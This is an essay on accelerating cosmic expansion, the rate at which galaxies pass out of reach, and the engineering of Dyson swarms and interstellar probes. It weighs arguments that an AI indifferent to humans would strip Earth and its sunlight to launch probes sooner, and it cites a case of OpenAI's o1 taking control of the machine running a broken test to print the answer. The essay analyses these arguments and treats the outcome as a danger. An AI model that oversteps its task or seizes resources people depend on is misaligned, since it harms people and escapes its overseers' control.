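# Time-critical cosmic expansion and the early use of Earth's and the Sun's resources

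## Galaxies passing out of reach, and how Earth comes into the question

The expansion of space is speeding up, so distant galaxies keep passing permanently beyond the reach of anything that could set out from Earth, at an average of about three a year. An agent that wants as much of the universe as it can get, whether a human civilisation or an artificial intelligence, therefore loses some of it by waiting. Some writers on the risks of advanced AI have concluded that this could endanger Earth. Probes bound for other galaxies take energy and material to build and launch, and the nearest supplies are the planets and the Sun. Humans live on one of those planets and depend on sunlight. Whether an agent in a hurry would have a reason to use up these supplies depends on some cosmology, a good deal of engineering, and what the agent values.

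### Expansion and the event horizon

Astronomers discovered the expansion in the 1920s, when they found that most galaxies are moving away from ours at speeds proportional to their distance. The relation is v = HD, where D is the distance to a galaxy, v is the speed at which that distance grows, and H is the expansion rate. The expansion is usually compared to stretching a rubber band with ink marks on it, where every mark moves away from every other and none is at the centre. Gravity keeps the solar system, the Milky Way and the Local Group (the collection of 55 galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs) from expanding, but the gaps between such groups grow.

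A distance that changes during the journey is awkward to reason with, so cosmologists use comoving distance, which factors out the expansion. They divide the actual distance at any date by the scale factor, a number that tracks how much space has stretched and that equals 1 today. Galaxies stay roughly fixed when measured this way, but a traveller covers less and less comoving distance each year as space expands. A beam of light leaving Earth today covers one comoving light-year in its first year. Once space has doubled in scale, the beam will cover only half a comoving light-year per year, and after another doubling, a quarter.

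Whether such a beam can eventually reach every galaxy depends on how those shrinking steps add up. In a universe containing only matter, gravity slows the expansion, and each doubling of scale takes about 2.8 times as long as the one before. During each doubling, the beam moves across the grid half as fast as during the previous one but has 2.8 times as long, so it crosses more of the grid each time and eventually reaches any galaxy. An introductory text, *The expanding universe* (2017), works through this case and finds no finite limit to the beam's reach.

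In the late 1990s astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and they call whatever drives the acceleration dark energy. In the standard model of cosmology, matter thins out as space grows but the density of dark energy stays constant, so the expansion tends towards a steady exponential in which lengths double about every 12 billion years. Measured on a grid that expands with space, light then covers about 8.7 billion light-years during one doubling, half as much during the next, and so on, so the total never exceeds about 17.3 billion light-years. For a beam leaving today the limit is slightly lower, 16.5 billion light-years, because the expansion rate is still falling towards its final value.

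The boundary at that distance is the event horizon. The cosmologist Tamara Davis (2025), in *The Expanding Universe*, stresses that an event horizon exists only if the universe's expansion accelerates. The idea of losing galaxies for good therefore depends on dark energy, about which recent measurements have raised some doubts.

Cosmologists usually describe the horizon as a sphere around us beyond which events happening today will never be visible from here. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) points out that, by symmetry, the same sphere contains everything that a signal sent from here today at the speed of light could ever reach, and names it the affectable universe. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, on Ord's estimate, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Ord rounded the galaxy count up from 17.5 billion, a figure calculated from survey data. The count is uncertain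 because there may be many more small, faint galaxies than astronomers have allowed for.

The observable universe has a comoving radius of 46.4 billion light-years, and anybody here could ever affect fewer than 5% of the galaxies in it. Once a galaxy crosses the horizon, travellers who have yet to leave can no longer reach it, though those already on their way may still arrive. The galaxy also remains visible. Those crossing now have a redshift of about 1.8, which means that their light arrives stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Davis points out that the Hubble Deep Field, a famous photograph of very distant galaxies, mainly shows ones that are now beyond the horizon. Telescopes still pick up the light they gave off long ago.

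Light can still reach some galaxies that are receding faster than light, because the expansion carries the beam outward too. The limit is the event horizon, which is farther away than the 14.4 billion light-years at which galaxies recede at the speed of light. That shorter distance is often mistaken for the limit.

### The rate of loss

The yearly loss takes one line to derive. A signal that leaves a year late misses its first year of travel, worth one light-year on today's grid, so the radius of the affectable universe shrinks by one comoving light-year a year. Volume goes as the cube of the radius, and a small proportional change in the radius therefore changes the volume by three times that proportion:

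share lost per year ≈ 3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is roughly one part in five billion. Spread over the galaxies in the affectable universe, it gives Ord's figure of about three a year. The figure is an average, since galaxies drop out in clumps, a whole gravitationally bound group or cluster at a time. For longer delays Ord gives these losses:

| Delay before departure | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
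|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

For delays of up to about a hundred million years, the loss is very nearly proportional to the delay, and it takes about 50 million years to lose the first 1%. Later the curve flattens, because fewer galaxies remain to be lost and the horizon closes in more slowly. By the date in the last row, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group remain within reach, out of 20 billion.

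The delays that matter for Earth are likely to be far shorter than any in the table, and the proportional rule is accurate enough for them. On average, a day's delay puts less than a hundredth of a galaxy out of reach, and a century's delay about 300 galaxies. The galaxies lost are always the outermost ones, which a probe would have reached last. Probes travelling at the speed of light would reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion, but a journey to the edge would take forever.

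Real probes would travel more slowly than light. If a probe keeps up a constant fraction of light speed, its reach is that fraction of 16.5 billion light-years, and the volume it can reach is proportional to the cube of that fraction. At a tenth of light speed, it could reach a thousandth of the affectable universe, or about 20 million galaxies. A year's delay then shortens the radius of 1.65 billion light-years by a tenth of a light-year. The fractional loss of volume is three times the fractional loss of radius, which gives the same one part in five billion as before. But the number of galaxies lost is a thousand times smaller, about one every three centuries.

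The rule holds down to about 2% of light speed. Below that, a probe travels too short a distance for the uneven distribution of galaxies to average out. The rule also applies only if the probe makes up the speed it loses on the way, because cosmic expansion reduces the momentum of anything coasting through intergalactic space.

The yearly loss can be described as three galaxies or as one part in five billion of the galaxies within reach, and the two descriptions leave very different impressions. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, favours the fraction: "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters". That is a judgement about value, and an agent could reject it without making any mistake about cosmology.

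### From distant galaxies to one planet

Plans for reaching billions of galaxies usually start with self-replicating probes, spacecraft that use material at their destination to build copies of themselves and other machinery. A probe can be small because it does not have to carry a settlement, and its copies can spread from star to star. The main difficulty is the launch, because accelerating even a small craft to a large fraction of light speed takes a great deal of energy. If the craft has to brake with rockets when it arrives, the fuel for braking adds to the mass that must be launched.

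The obvious source of energy is the Sun, which puts out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, some thirty trillion times what humanity uses. A Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting a star, could capture much of that output. The material would come from planetary disassembly, which means taking a planet apart and lifting its material into space for construction. The best-known design starts with Mercury. Collectors already in orbit would power the mining and building of more, so the system would grow exponentially, at a pace set by its doubling time, the time it needs to double its capacity.

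No resources outside the solar system are close enough to be an alternative at this stage. The Sun is 8 light-minutes away, and the next nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light-years away. According to the essay *On Eating the Sun*, the Sun "contains the vast majority of mass within 4 light-years".

Humans use very little of this. They live on one planet, which has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, and depend on the sunlight that falls on it. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. This share is the area of the disc Earth presents to the Sun, πR², divided by the area of the sphere over which the light has spread by the time it reaches Earth, 4πd². The ratio simplifies to (R/2d)², where R is Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres.

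The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, uses the same figure to ask whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would leave a gap in its collectors for Earth's benefit. (The number happens to resemble the yearly loss of galaxies, 1.8 parts in ten billion. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

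A full swarm built without regard for Earth would leave the planet dark, even if nobody touched it. Sparing Earth so that it stays habitable would mean leaving both the planet and its sunlight alone, which is much more than keeping humans alive would require. Yudkowsky estimates that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts for everyone, which is only a few millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth. People might live in shelters on a small fraction of that sunlight, and people who existed only as computer emulations would not need a planet.

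An expanding agent that spared Earth could lose resources in two ways. It would permanently give up the matter and energy it left to humans, and it would lose part of the affectable universe if its first probes left later as a result. The first loss is far smaller. Ord puts the starlight of the affectable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts and the sunlight that Earth intercepts at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, so the agent would permanently give up about 5 parts in 10³⁰ of the light. It would lose about as much by delaying the launch by a trillionth of a second. For an agent aiming to reach other galaxies, Earth's sunlight therefore hardly matters as a stock of energy and matters, if at all, for the time it might save.

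### The argument in six steps

The case for using Earth early runs as follows.

1. The resources within an agent's reach shrink as time passes. *Open question: do galaxies really pass out of reach for good, or might dark energy fade?*
2. By the agent's lights, more resources are better. *Open question: how much better, and is a billionth of the universe a small price?*
3. An earlier launch secures more of them. *Open question: what would rivals change? For a lone agent the horizon fixes the gain, while among competitors a head start might decide who gets a galaxy at all.*
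4. Using nearby matter and energy brings the launch forward. *Open question: how soon could probes leave, and how long would sparing humans hold them up?*
5. The planet and the sunlight on which humans depend are among the nearest matter and energy. *Open question: how much time would they save, given everything else close at hand?*
6. So the agent should use them early. *Open question: is the gain worth the price, if the agent places any value on humans or on Earth?*

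The second step is strongest under linear values, where each additional galaxy is worth as much as the first. An agent whose wants are easier to satisfy may not care at all about the far edge of the affectable universe. Even if it always prefers more galaxies, it could consider the last few worth almost nothing.

The inference from the fourth step to the fifth is weaker. It is easy to accept that nearby material speeds up a launch and that Earth is nearby material, but it doesn't follow that using Earth would speed up the launch. There are other planets, and more than 99.9999999% of the Sun's light misses Earth. If an agent could launch its first probes from those supplies alone, taking Earth as well might save it years, hours, or no time at all. The argument needs an estimate of the time saved, which can't be derived from the general principle that using nearer material allows an earlier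 launch.

### A prediction and a moral claim

The "should" in the sixth step can mean that using Earth early would be rational for an agent with certain goals, in which case the argument is a prediction about what such an agent will do. It can also mean that using Earth early would be morally right.

Most of the writing on AI that addresses this question predicts that an AI would use Earth's resources early. *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), by the AI researcher Nate Soares, argues that an AI truly indifferent to humans would consume the biosphere for energy. The extra energy could speed up the AI's thinking, its designs or its probes, and any such speed-up would let it reach more galaxies before they cross the horizon. In a follow-up interview with the podcast *Bankless*, Yudkowsky makes the more modest point that by using the readily accessible energy on Earth's surface, "You get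 to colonize the universe slightly earlier". *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) lists industrial expansion among the main ways people might die after AIs took control, either because the oceans boil or because the AIs take the biosphere apart for energy and material.

These writers all describe the outcome as a danger, and their prediction depends on the AI being "indifferent" to humans. Soares says explicitly that the post does not try to show that an AI will be indifferent, only what follows if it is. Yudkowsky grants in the interview that an AI would need to care about humans only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them, but he also thinks that building in a tiny amount of care is as hard as building in the full amount. The prediction could therefore be wrong if using Earth's resources saved an agent no time, or if the agent had even a slight reason, whatever its origin, to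 leave humans alone.

The moral claim has fewer defenders. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in *Bioethics*, argues that people have a strong moral reason to provide a much better world for future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. If it becomes possible to create artificial beings with whatever traits their makers choose, the paper argues, humans ought to engineer their own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to beings with better lives. This argument rests on better use of resources, so it would apply to Earth even if no galaxy ever passed out of reach. The loss of galaxies makes it more urgent for anyone who holds that a larger number of good lives makes a better universe, since each lost galaxy could have held a great many such lives.

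Evidence about how AIs behave doesn't help defend that kind of moral claim. Anyone defending it has to show that the replacements would have lives that count morally, that their gain can justify what happens to the people already here, and that nobody's rights rule it out. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the prediction but think the result would be a catastrophe. Someone else could accept the moral claim but doubt that any AI would ever act on it.

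The two versions also require very different amounts of time saved. An agent wholly indifferent to humans would take Earth's material and sunlight for any net gain, even if they advanced the launch by only a day. Someone defending the same act on moral grounds would have to argue that the gain from that day, less than a hundredth of a galaxy, is worth more than the human species and its planet.

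## How quickly probes could be launched from this solar system

The time an agent could save by using Earth depends on how soon probes could leave without it and on what limits the speed of the launch effort. The most detailed estimate is in *Eternity in six hours*, by Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They conclude that a Dyson swarm could supply enough energy in six hours to launch probes to hundreds of millions of galaxies, and that building the swarm from the planet Mercury would take about 31 years. Their preprint has the full launch plan, while the journal version has only a paragraph on it.

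Armstrong and Sandberg describe their method as exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task humans can do. They admit that it's much easier to show that a machine is compatible with physics than to estimate when anyone could make one. Their estimate of 31 years to dismantle Mercury therefore starts when the first panels begin working there, and they don't say when that would be.

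### A 30-gram payload

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the self-copying payload, or replicator, would weigh 30 grams, by analogy with living things. An acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram, is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. A replicator landing on an asteroid would have a harder job, so they allow more mass for its AI and manipulator arms. The data would take up little of the 30 grams, since DNA stores almost 10²¹ bits per gram. Nobody knows how to build such a device. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design for a fusion-powered replicator that would have needed 500 years to copy itself.

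A launcher in the solar system would supply the speed, so the probe would carry fuel only for braking, but that fuel makes up nearly all of its mass. The relativistic rocket equation gives

launch mass ÷ payload mass = exp(artanh(v) ÷ w)

where v is the speed that the probe has to shed, w is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust (both as fractions of light speed), and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For a fusion rocket, w is about 0.084. Braking from 80% of light speed then takes a launch mass about 450,000 times the payload, or nearly 14 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 15. Braking from 99% with the same rocket would take more than a billion tonnes. They therefore match each type of rocket to a speed it can handle.

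| Braking method | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time with a full swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

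Probes without rockets would rely on cosmic expansion to slow them down, which works only for distant galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts are well below Ord's 20 billion, partly because their probes coast and because they count only bright galaxies. A fusion probe could cover 13.2 billion comoving light-years if it could maintain 80% of light speed, but one that coasts covers only 7.6 billion.

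The spare probes are insurance against dust. At 99% of light speed, a speck of about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a hand grenade, which is as much as the design assumes a probe can survive. The number of probes needed for one to get through is

R = exp(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section (1 square centimetre when packed for the journey) and ρ is the density of dangerous particles. For the farthest galaxies at 99% of light speed, R comes to about 31, and Armstrong and Sandberg send 40 to be safe. At the lower speeds R is below 2, so they send pairs.

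### Six hours of sunlight

The six hours in the title come from the fusion case, which needs the most energy of the four. A probe's kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², and at 80% of light speed γ is 1.67.

- One probe: 0.67 × 15,000 kg × c² ≈ 9 × 10²⁰ joules
- All 1.52 billion probes: 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules
- Power available: 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts from the Sun × ⅓ (collectors) × ½ (launcher) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts
- Time: 1.37 × 10³⁰ ÷ 6.3 × 10²⁵ ≈ 21,600 seconds, or six hours

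A partial swarm would be enough for a launch on this scale. The launch time is inversely proportional to the share of sunlight the swarm captures, so a swarm a thousandth of the full size could launch every fusion probe in 250 days. Armstrong and Sandberg say that aiming for clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could cut the energy needed by another factor of a hundred or a thousand.

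"Eternity in Six Hours" says little about the launcher. It mentions coilguns (long rows of electromagnets), lasers and particle beams, and argues that it would be very surprising if none of them worked. Even if a coilgun accelerated a probe at a million times Earth's gravity, reaching 80% of light speed would take a track about six million kilometres long, roughly 16 times the distance to the Moon.

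### The weakest assumptions

Armstrong and Sandberg consider the dust density and the rockets' energy efficiency the most vulnerable parts of the design. Its requirements depend exponentially on both, so small errors have large effects. With ten times as much dust, the number of probes needed per galaxy would be raised to the tenth power, giving up to about a thousand for the slower probes and hundreds of trillions for those sent to the farthest galaxies at 99% of light speed. They concede that reaching anything outside the Local Group would then become problematic. If the fusion rocket converted half as much of its fuel into energy, the launch mass would rise about 220-fold, and the six hours would become 55 days.

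The energy required is simply proportional to the payload's mass. With the 500-tonne replicator, the fusion launch would occupy a full swarm for 11,400 years. An agent would still lose only about two millionths of the galaxies within reach, but anyone hoping to save a few years by using Earth could look for much larger time savings in the probe's design.

Some of the fuel would decay during the trip. The fusion figures are based on tritium, which has a half-life of 12 years, while most of the journeys last billions of years. A probe could instead carry deuterium and helium-3, which are stable and release about as much energy. Fission probes have no such easy substitute for uranium-235, which has a half-life of 700 million years.

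Dust is also far denser inside galaxies than between them, and Armstrong and Sandberg accept that launching directly from the Sun may be unfeasible. In that case, they propose staging points a few kiloparsecs (roughly 10,000 light-years) outside the Milky Way. Reaching them would take more than 10,000 years, far longer than building the swarm. The solar system would also need less energy, because it would only have to launch enough probes to establish the staging points.

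### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg would build the swarm from Mercury, which is close to the Sun, is rich in metal and has weak gravity. Lifting all of Mercury's material out of its gravity would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, somewhat more than launching all the fusion probes. No power source could supply that much energy at the start, so the swarm's collectors would have to supply it as their number grows.

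1. Solar panels covering one square kilometre of Mercury supply the first power.
2. A tenth of the energy throws material into space, at about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes on breaking chemical bonds, refining and losses.
3. Factories turn half of the material into collectors and place them in orbit, which takes five years.
4. The collectors convert a third of the sunlight that hits them into usable power and beam it to Mercury, where it lifts more material.

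On these assumptions Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

The five years of processing matter more than anything else in the list, because lifting the material takes little time. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre. Of this, 300 watts (a third of a tenth) goes into lifting. A square metre of collector weighs 3.9 kilograms, as much as an iron sheet half a millimetre thick, and making it requires twice its weight in rock. One collector can therefore lift the material for another of the same size in less than three days.

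In those five years, each square metre of the swarm lifts enough material for about 670 more. A full swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun covers 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, and a single square kilometre can grow to that size in six rounds of 670-fold growth. If the material moved in five-year batches, this would take 30 years, close to the preprint's result.

In the same rough calculation, the total time depends much more on processing time than on the other assumptions. If a tenth as much energy went into lifting, each round would bring only 67-fold growth, and the job would take nine rounds, or 45 years. Starting with a hundred square kilometres of panels would save less than four years. Cutting the processing time to six months would also reduce growth to 67-fold per round, but the nine rounds would take less than five years in total. With one month of processing, the total would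 fall to about 16 months.

Armstrong and Sandberg don't derive the five-year figure from a factory design. Sandberg has since said that his main difficulty is working out how many of each kind of machine to build, and when.

### Focusing, waste heat and thinner collectors

By the end, the swarm would be sending a large share of the Sun's output to Mercury. One critic objected that mirrors and lenses can't focus sunlight that tightly. They can't make a target brighter than the source, so at best they could surround Mercury with light as bright as the Sun's surface. That would deliver about 5 × 10²¹ watts, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's output. Sandberg replied that the collectors would convert sunlight into electricity and transmit it as microwaves, with some losses. This answers the objection because the optical limit applies only to redirected sunlight.

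Waste heat is a more serious problem. If all of the Sun's power ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, according to the blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. Rock and iron melt at around 2,000 kelvin, and even the most heat-resistant known material melts at about 4,000. At 2,000 kelvin, Mercury can radiate only 7 × 10¹⁹ watts. If each joule spent lifting material produces one joule of heat, removing the planet would take about 850 years at 2,000 kelvin and about 50 years at 4,000. The post concludes that the plan would reach its heat limit about two decades in, and would then need decades to millennia longer than the preprint allows. Storing the heat underground would help only briefly, since full solar power would warm the entire planet by more than a degree per second.

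The heat limit rules out the 31-year schedule for removing Mercury, but it delays the probes much less. Machinery working at 2,000 kelvin could still lift enough material each year for 0.07% of a full swarm, even with collectors as heavy as the preprint's. In about a year and a half, it could lift enough for 0.1% of a swarm, which is sufficient for the 250-day launch. With the preprint's less efficient lifting, which produces nine joules of heat for every joule of lift, the launch would take some years longer. Processing the material would add more time in either case.

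Thinner collectors avoid most of the problem. The pressure of sunlight limits how light they can be, because it would push a sheet lighter than about 0.8 grams per square metre away from the Sun. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026), a study of the traces that alien technology might leave on the Moon, uses this limit to calculate that a full swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun would have a mass of at least about 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, less than a tenth of the mass of the asteroid belt. A swarm of the same sheets at Mercury's distance would use about a ten-thousandth of Mercury's mass, and machinery at 2,000 kelvin could lift enough rock for it in under four months.

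Sandberg now prefers light foil to the heavier collectors of 2013, and says that the largest asteroids would provide enough material without dismantling Mercury. Asteroids also have weaker gravity than Mercury, and miners could spread the heat from mining over many of them. The minimum weight for the foil is optimistic, though, because iron foil that light would be a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, and the figure includes no mass for struts or generators.

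### Keeping a swarm from destroying itself

Collectors on crossing orbits would eventually collide, and the fragments would hit others. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated how long a swarm would last if nobody steered it and its orbits were random. The average time before a collector is hit is roughly

orbital period ÷ (2π × share of the star's light that the swarm blocks)

For a full swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, this is about two months. Lacki estimates that the resulting cascade, in which fragments grind the whole swarm to dust, has a characteristic time of just over two days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) also finds that a full swarm with random orbits would immediately destroy itself if left alone.

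These results apply to abandoned swarms. A working one could steer its collectors and keep their orbits apart. Lacki asks whether such structures could last long enough for astronomers to find them. Longevity is also a concern in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), according to which a swarm made from Mercury could take only decades to build, but it is doubtful that anyone could maintain one long enough to change how the Sun ages. Launching probes takes far less time than either of these. By Lacki's formula, even with collectors on random orbits, a thousandth of a swarm at Mercury's distance would go about 40 years before the average collector was hit.

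Very light foil could also hover instead of orbiting, held up against the Sun's gravity by the pressure of sunlight. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, shows that a swarm of hovering reflectors is normally unstable, but a dense enough cloud can in principle stabilise itself without any control. The model is simplified and treats each reflector as rigid, but it suggests that at least one arrangement of the foil would not need constant correction.

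### How fast industry could double

Since the processing time largely determines the schedule, the 31 years depend on how fast automated factories could grow. Going from one square kilometre of collectors to a full swarm takes 55 doublings, and a thousandth of a swarm takes 45. The preprint's loop doubles about every six months. Other doubling times give very different dates:

| Doubling time | Time to a thousandth of a swarm | Time to a full swarm |
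|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 months | 13 months |
| 6 months | 23 years | 28 years |
| 1 year | 45 years | 55 years |
| 2 years | 90 years | 110 years |
| 3 years | 136 years | 166 years |

The best-documented recent estimate is that an automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work that humans do, and can therefore also operate robots. An economy could then manufacture its own workers and reinvest most of its output. Binder used the US government's tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

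The start would be slower because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the next. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that robot production now doubles about every three years on average, which is also slower than the model's eventual pace. It adds that output can't grow much faster than that until new factories open, and that a shortage of precision gears limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output.

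Davidson and MacAskill consider much faster growth in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discussing the case for doubling times of a week and the limits that natural resources would impose. They describe an "industrial explosion" in three phases: AIs direct human workers, then machines copy themselves, and finally manufacturing places individual atoms. Doubling every week would depend on technology from the last phase, whereas Binder's estimate uses existing production methods.

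Binder's figure is a better guide to what is possible than to what will happen. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is. The tables also describe factories on Earth, with suppliers, roads and an atmosphere, and contain no data on mining Mercury, so growth in space might be slower. It might instead be faster, because the 2017 methods were designed around human workers and sunlight at Mercury is nearly seven times as strong as at Earth.

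If the area of panels doubled every one or two years, the first large launch would come several decades to a century after the first square kilometre was built. Starting with a thousand times as many panels would save only ten doublings, or 10 to 20 years. A single probe could leave much sooner. On the preprint's schedule, the collectors in place after ten years could supply enough energy in about two weeks to launch one fusion probe.

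### What companies have filed and flown

Companies have begun putting computers into orbit to run AI on solar power, though most of these projects are still only plans. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Fortune (2026) reported that the filing described them as "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", which is one that can use the full power of its star.

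The FCC approved SpaceX's plan for one million orbital data centres on 25 November 2026. Its conditions require one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres across and orbit 500 to 1,002 kilometres above Earth (Szondy 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*).

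Blue Origin has filed to launch 51,600 satellites. The start-up Starcloud raised $250 million in August 2026 to run AI in orbit, but *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company will have difficulty booking launches once SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028.

The hardware in orbit is much more modest. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized test satellite carrying four AI chips. There is no air or water to carry heat away, so the chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time before they have to cool down (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*). The satellite will spend about a year on experiments, including tests of how radiation affects the chips.

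Even SpaceX's full plan is tiny compared with a Dyson swarm. In June the company showed a design for a 150-kilowatt satellite (Tech Times, *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling*, 2026). A million satellites of this design would use 150 billion watts, about 51 doublings short of the Sun's output. That is about fifty times the power of the one-square-kilometre array with which Armstrong and Sandberg start. But their array powers a mine whose output is made into more collectors, while satellites built on Earth and launched by rocket don't multiply in that way.

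## The case for using the nearest matter and sunlight first

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would use up Earth, even without hating people, if it wanted more resources, had no interest in people, and found Earth's matter and energy worth the effort of taking.

### Fuel on the ground

In the transcript of the 2023 *Bankless* follow-up, a host asks why an AI couldn't just leave for somewhere more interesting and ignore the people on Earth. Yudkowsky answers that it could if it wanted to, but otherwise there is "some initial early advantage" in consuming the energy on Earth's surface on the way out. He calls the advantage slight and gives no figure for it.

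Soares names the biosphere as a fuel, one that animals already burn by eating it. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he says that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day, though he is quoting from memory and hasn't redone the calculation in years. If that figure holds across Earth's land, burning everything alive there would release about 5 × 10²² joules, roughly a century of humanity's energy use at today's rate. A full Dyson swarm would collect that much in about a ten-thousandth of a second.

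The biosphere could therefore matter only at the very beginning, before an agent has much else, but it might matter a good deal then. An industry that grows by doubling reaches every later stage one doubling time sooner if it starts with twice as much energy and machinery. If Binder's estimate of a doubling time of about a year is right, this would gain the agent about three galaxies.

Earth's share of the available resources is also largest at the start. The usual comparisons set Earth against the whole Sun, but an agent that had only just taken control would have no swarm of collectors to capture the Sun's output. Its power stations, mines and factories would all be on Earth, where people live. This is probably the strongest argument for the prediction, although it leaves open how much of that industry an agent could use, and how fast, without making Earth uninhabitable.

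Soares anticipates the objection that Earth holds very little energy compared with the rest of the universe, so an AI might as well mine asteroids instead. He answers that even an untouched biosphere would freeze once the AI had enclosed the Sun or taken it apart. He adds that the AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect.

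That test is too lenient for an agent in a hurry. Machines cutting down forests can't make solar collectors at the same time, so harvesting the biosphere would have to recover the effort spent on it faster than the best other use of the same machines. Soares doesn't compare these uses.

### A gap in the collectors

Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* to rebut a claim he had often seen from "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible. They say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky replies that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, doesn't send $77 to everyone who asks, even though $77.18 is only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of his $170 billion fortune. Superintelligences would give up the same share of the Sun's light by leaving a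 gap for Earth in a Dyson swarm.

Arnault can easily afford $77 for a Lego set or an expensive cookie, but he would buy one only if he wanted it. Similarly, an agent needs some reason to make even a small sacrifice, and the size of the solar system isn't a reason. The argument is sound for an agent with no interest at all in Earth. Yudkowsky makes an exception for an agent with "some fondness" for something that lives here and needs sunlight. Whether an AI would have any such fondness is a separate dispute.

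People who hope that Earth could buy its sunlight often cite David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours of labour and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they swap, they need 25 and 45 hours.

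Both countries gain from trade, but the calculation assumes that both continue to exist and keep their land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but for many of them the work was worth less than the hay they ate. To keep its sunlight through trade, Earth would have to use it to make something that a superintelligence valued more than anything the superintelligence could make from the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if Earth could do this. In the *Bankless* interview, he similarly says that people still keep cows because cows turn grass into meat and nobody has yet been able to design a better machine for it.

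The prediction also depends on at least one superintelligence wanting all of the sunlight, even though a few gigawatts might be enough. Yudkowsky's main argument is about commercial incentives. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that built it would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training AIs to do that rewards persistence.

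His example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 on breaking into computers. In one exercise, the target failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model investigated, found a second fault that gave it control over the machine running the exercise, and started a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer. This shows that training can produce a model that works around obstacles to finish an assigned task, but it is weak evidence that such a model would try to acquire a star.

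Yudkowsky's more theoretical argument doesn't depend on any one model. He expects training to produce a jumble of perhaps a hundred goals. If even one has no limit in space, time or effort, the agent can always do slightly better with slightly more energy, which is enough to make it want the whole Sun. He also doesn't think laziness would be a reliable safeguard, because the easiest option for a lazy agent might be to build an energetic one to do its work.

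The sunlight argument doesn't depend on timing. The $77 stands for a permanent loss, and an agent that refused to accept it would eventually take Earth's light even if no galaxy ever passed out of reach. The remark on *Bankless* and Soares's point about fuel concern leaving sooner, so they give an agent a reason to take Earth near the start of its expansion, while people are still living here.

### A warning

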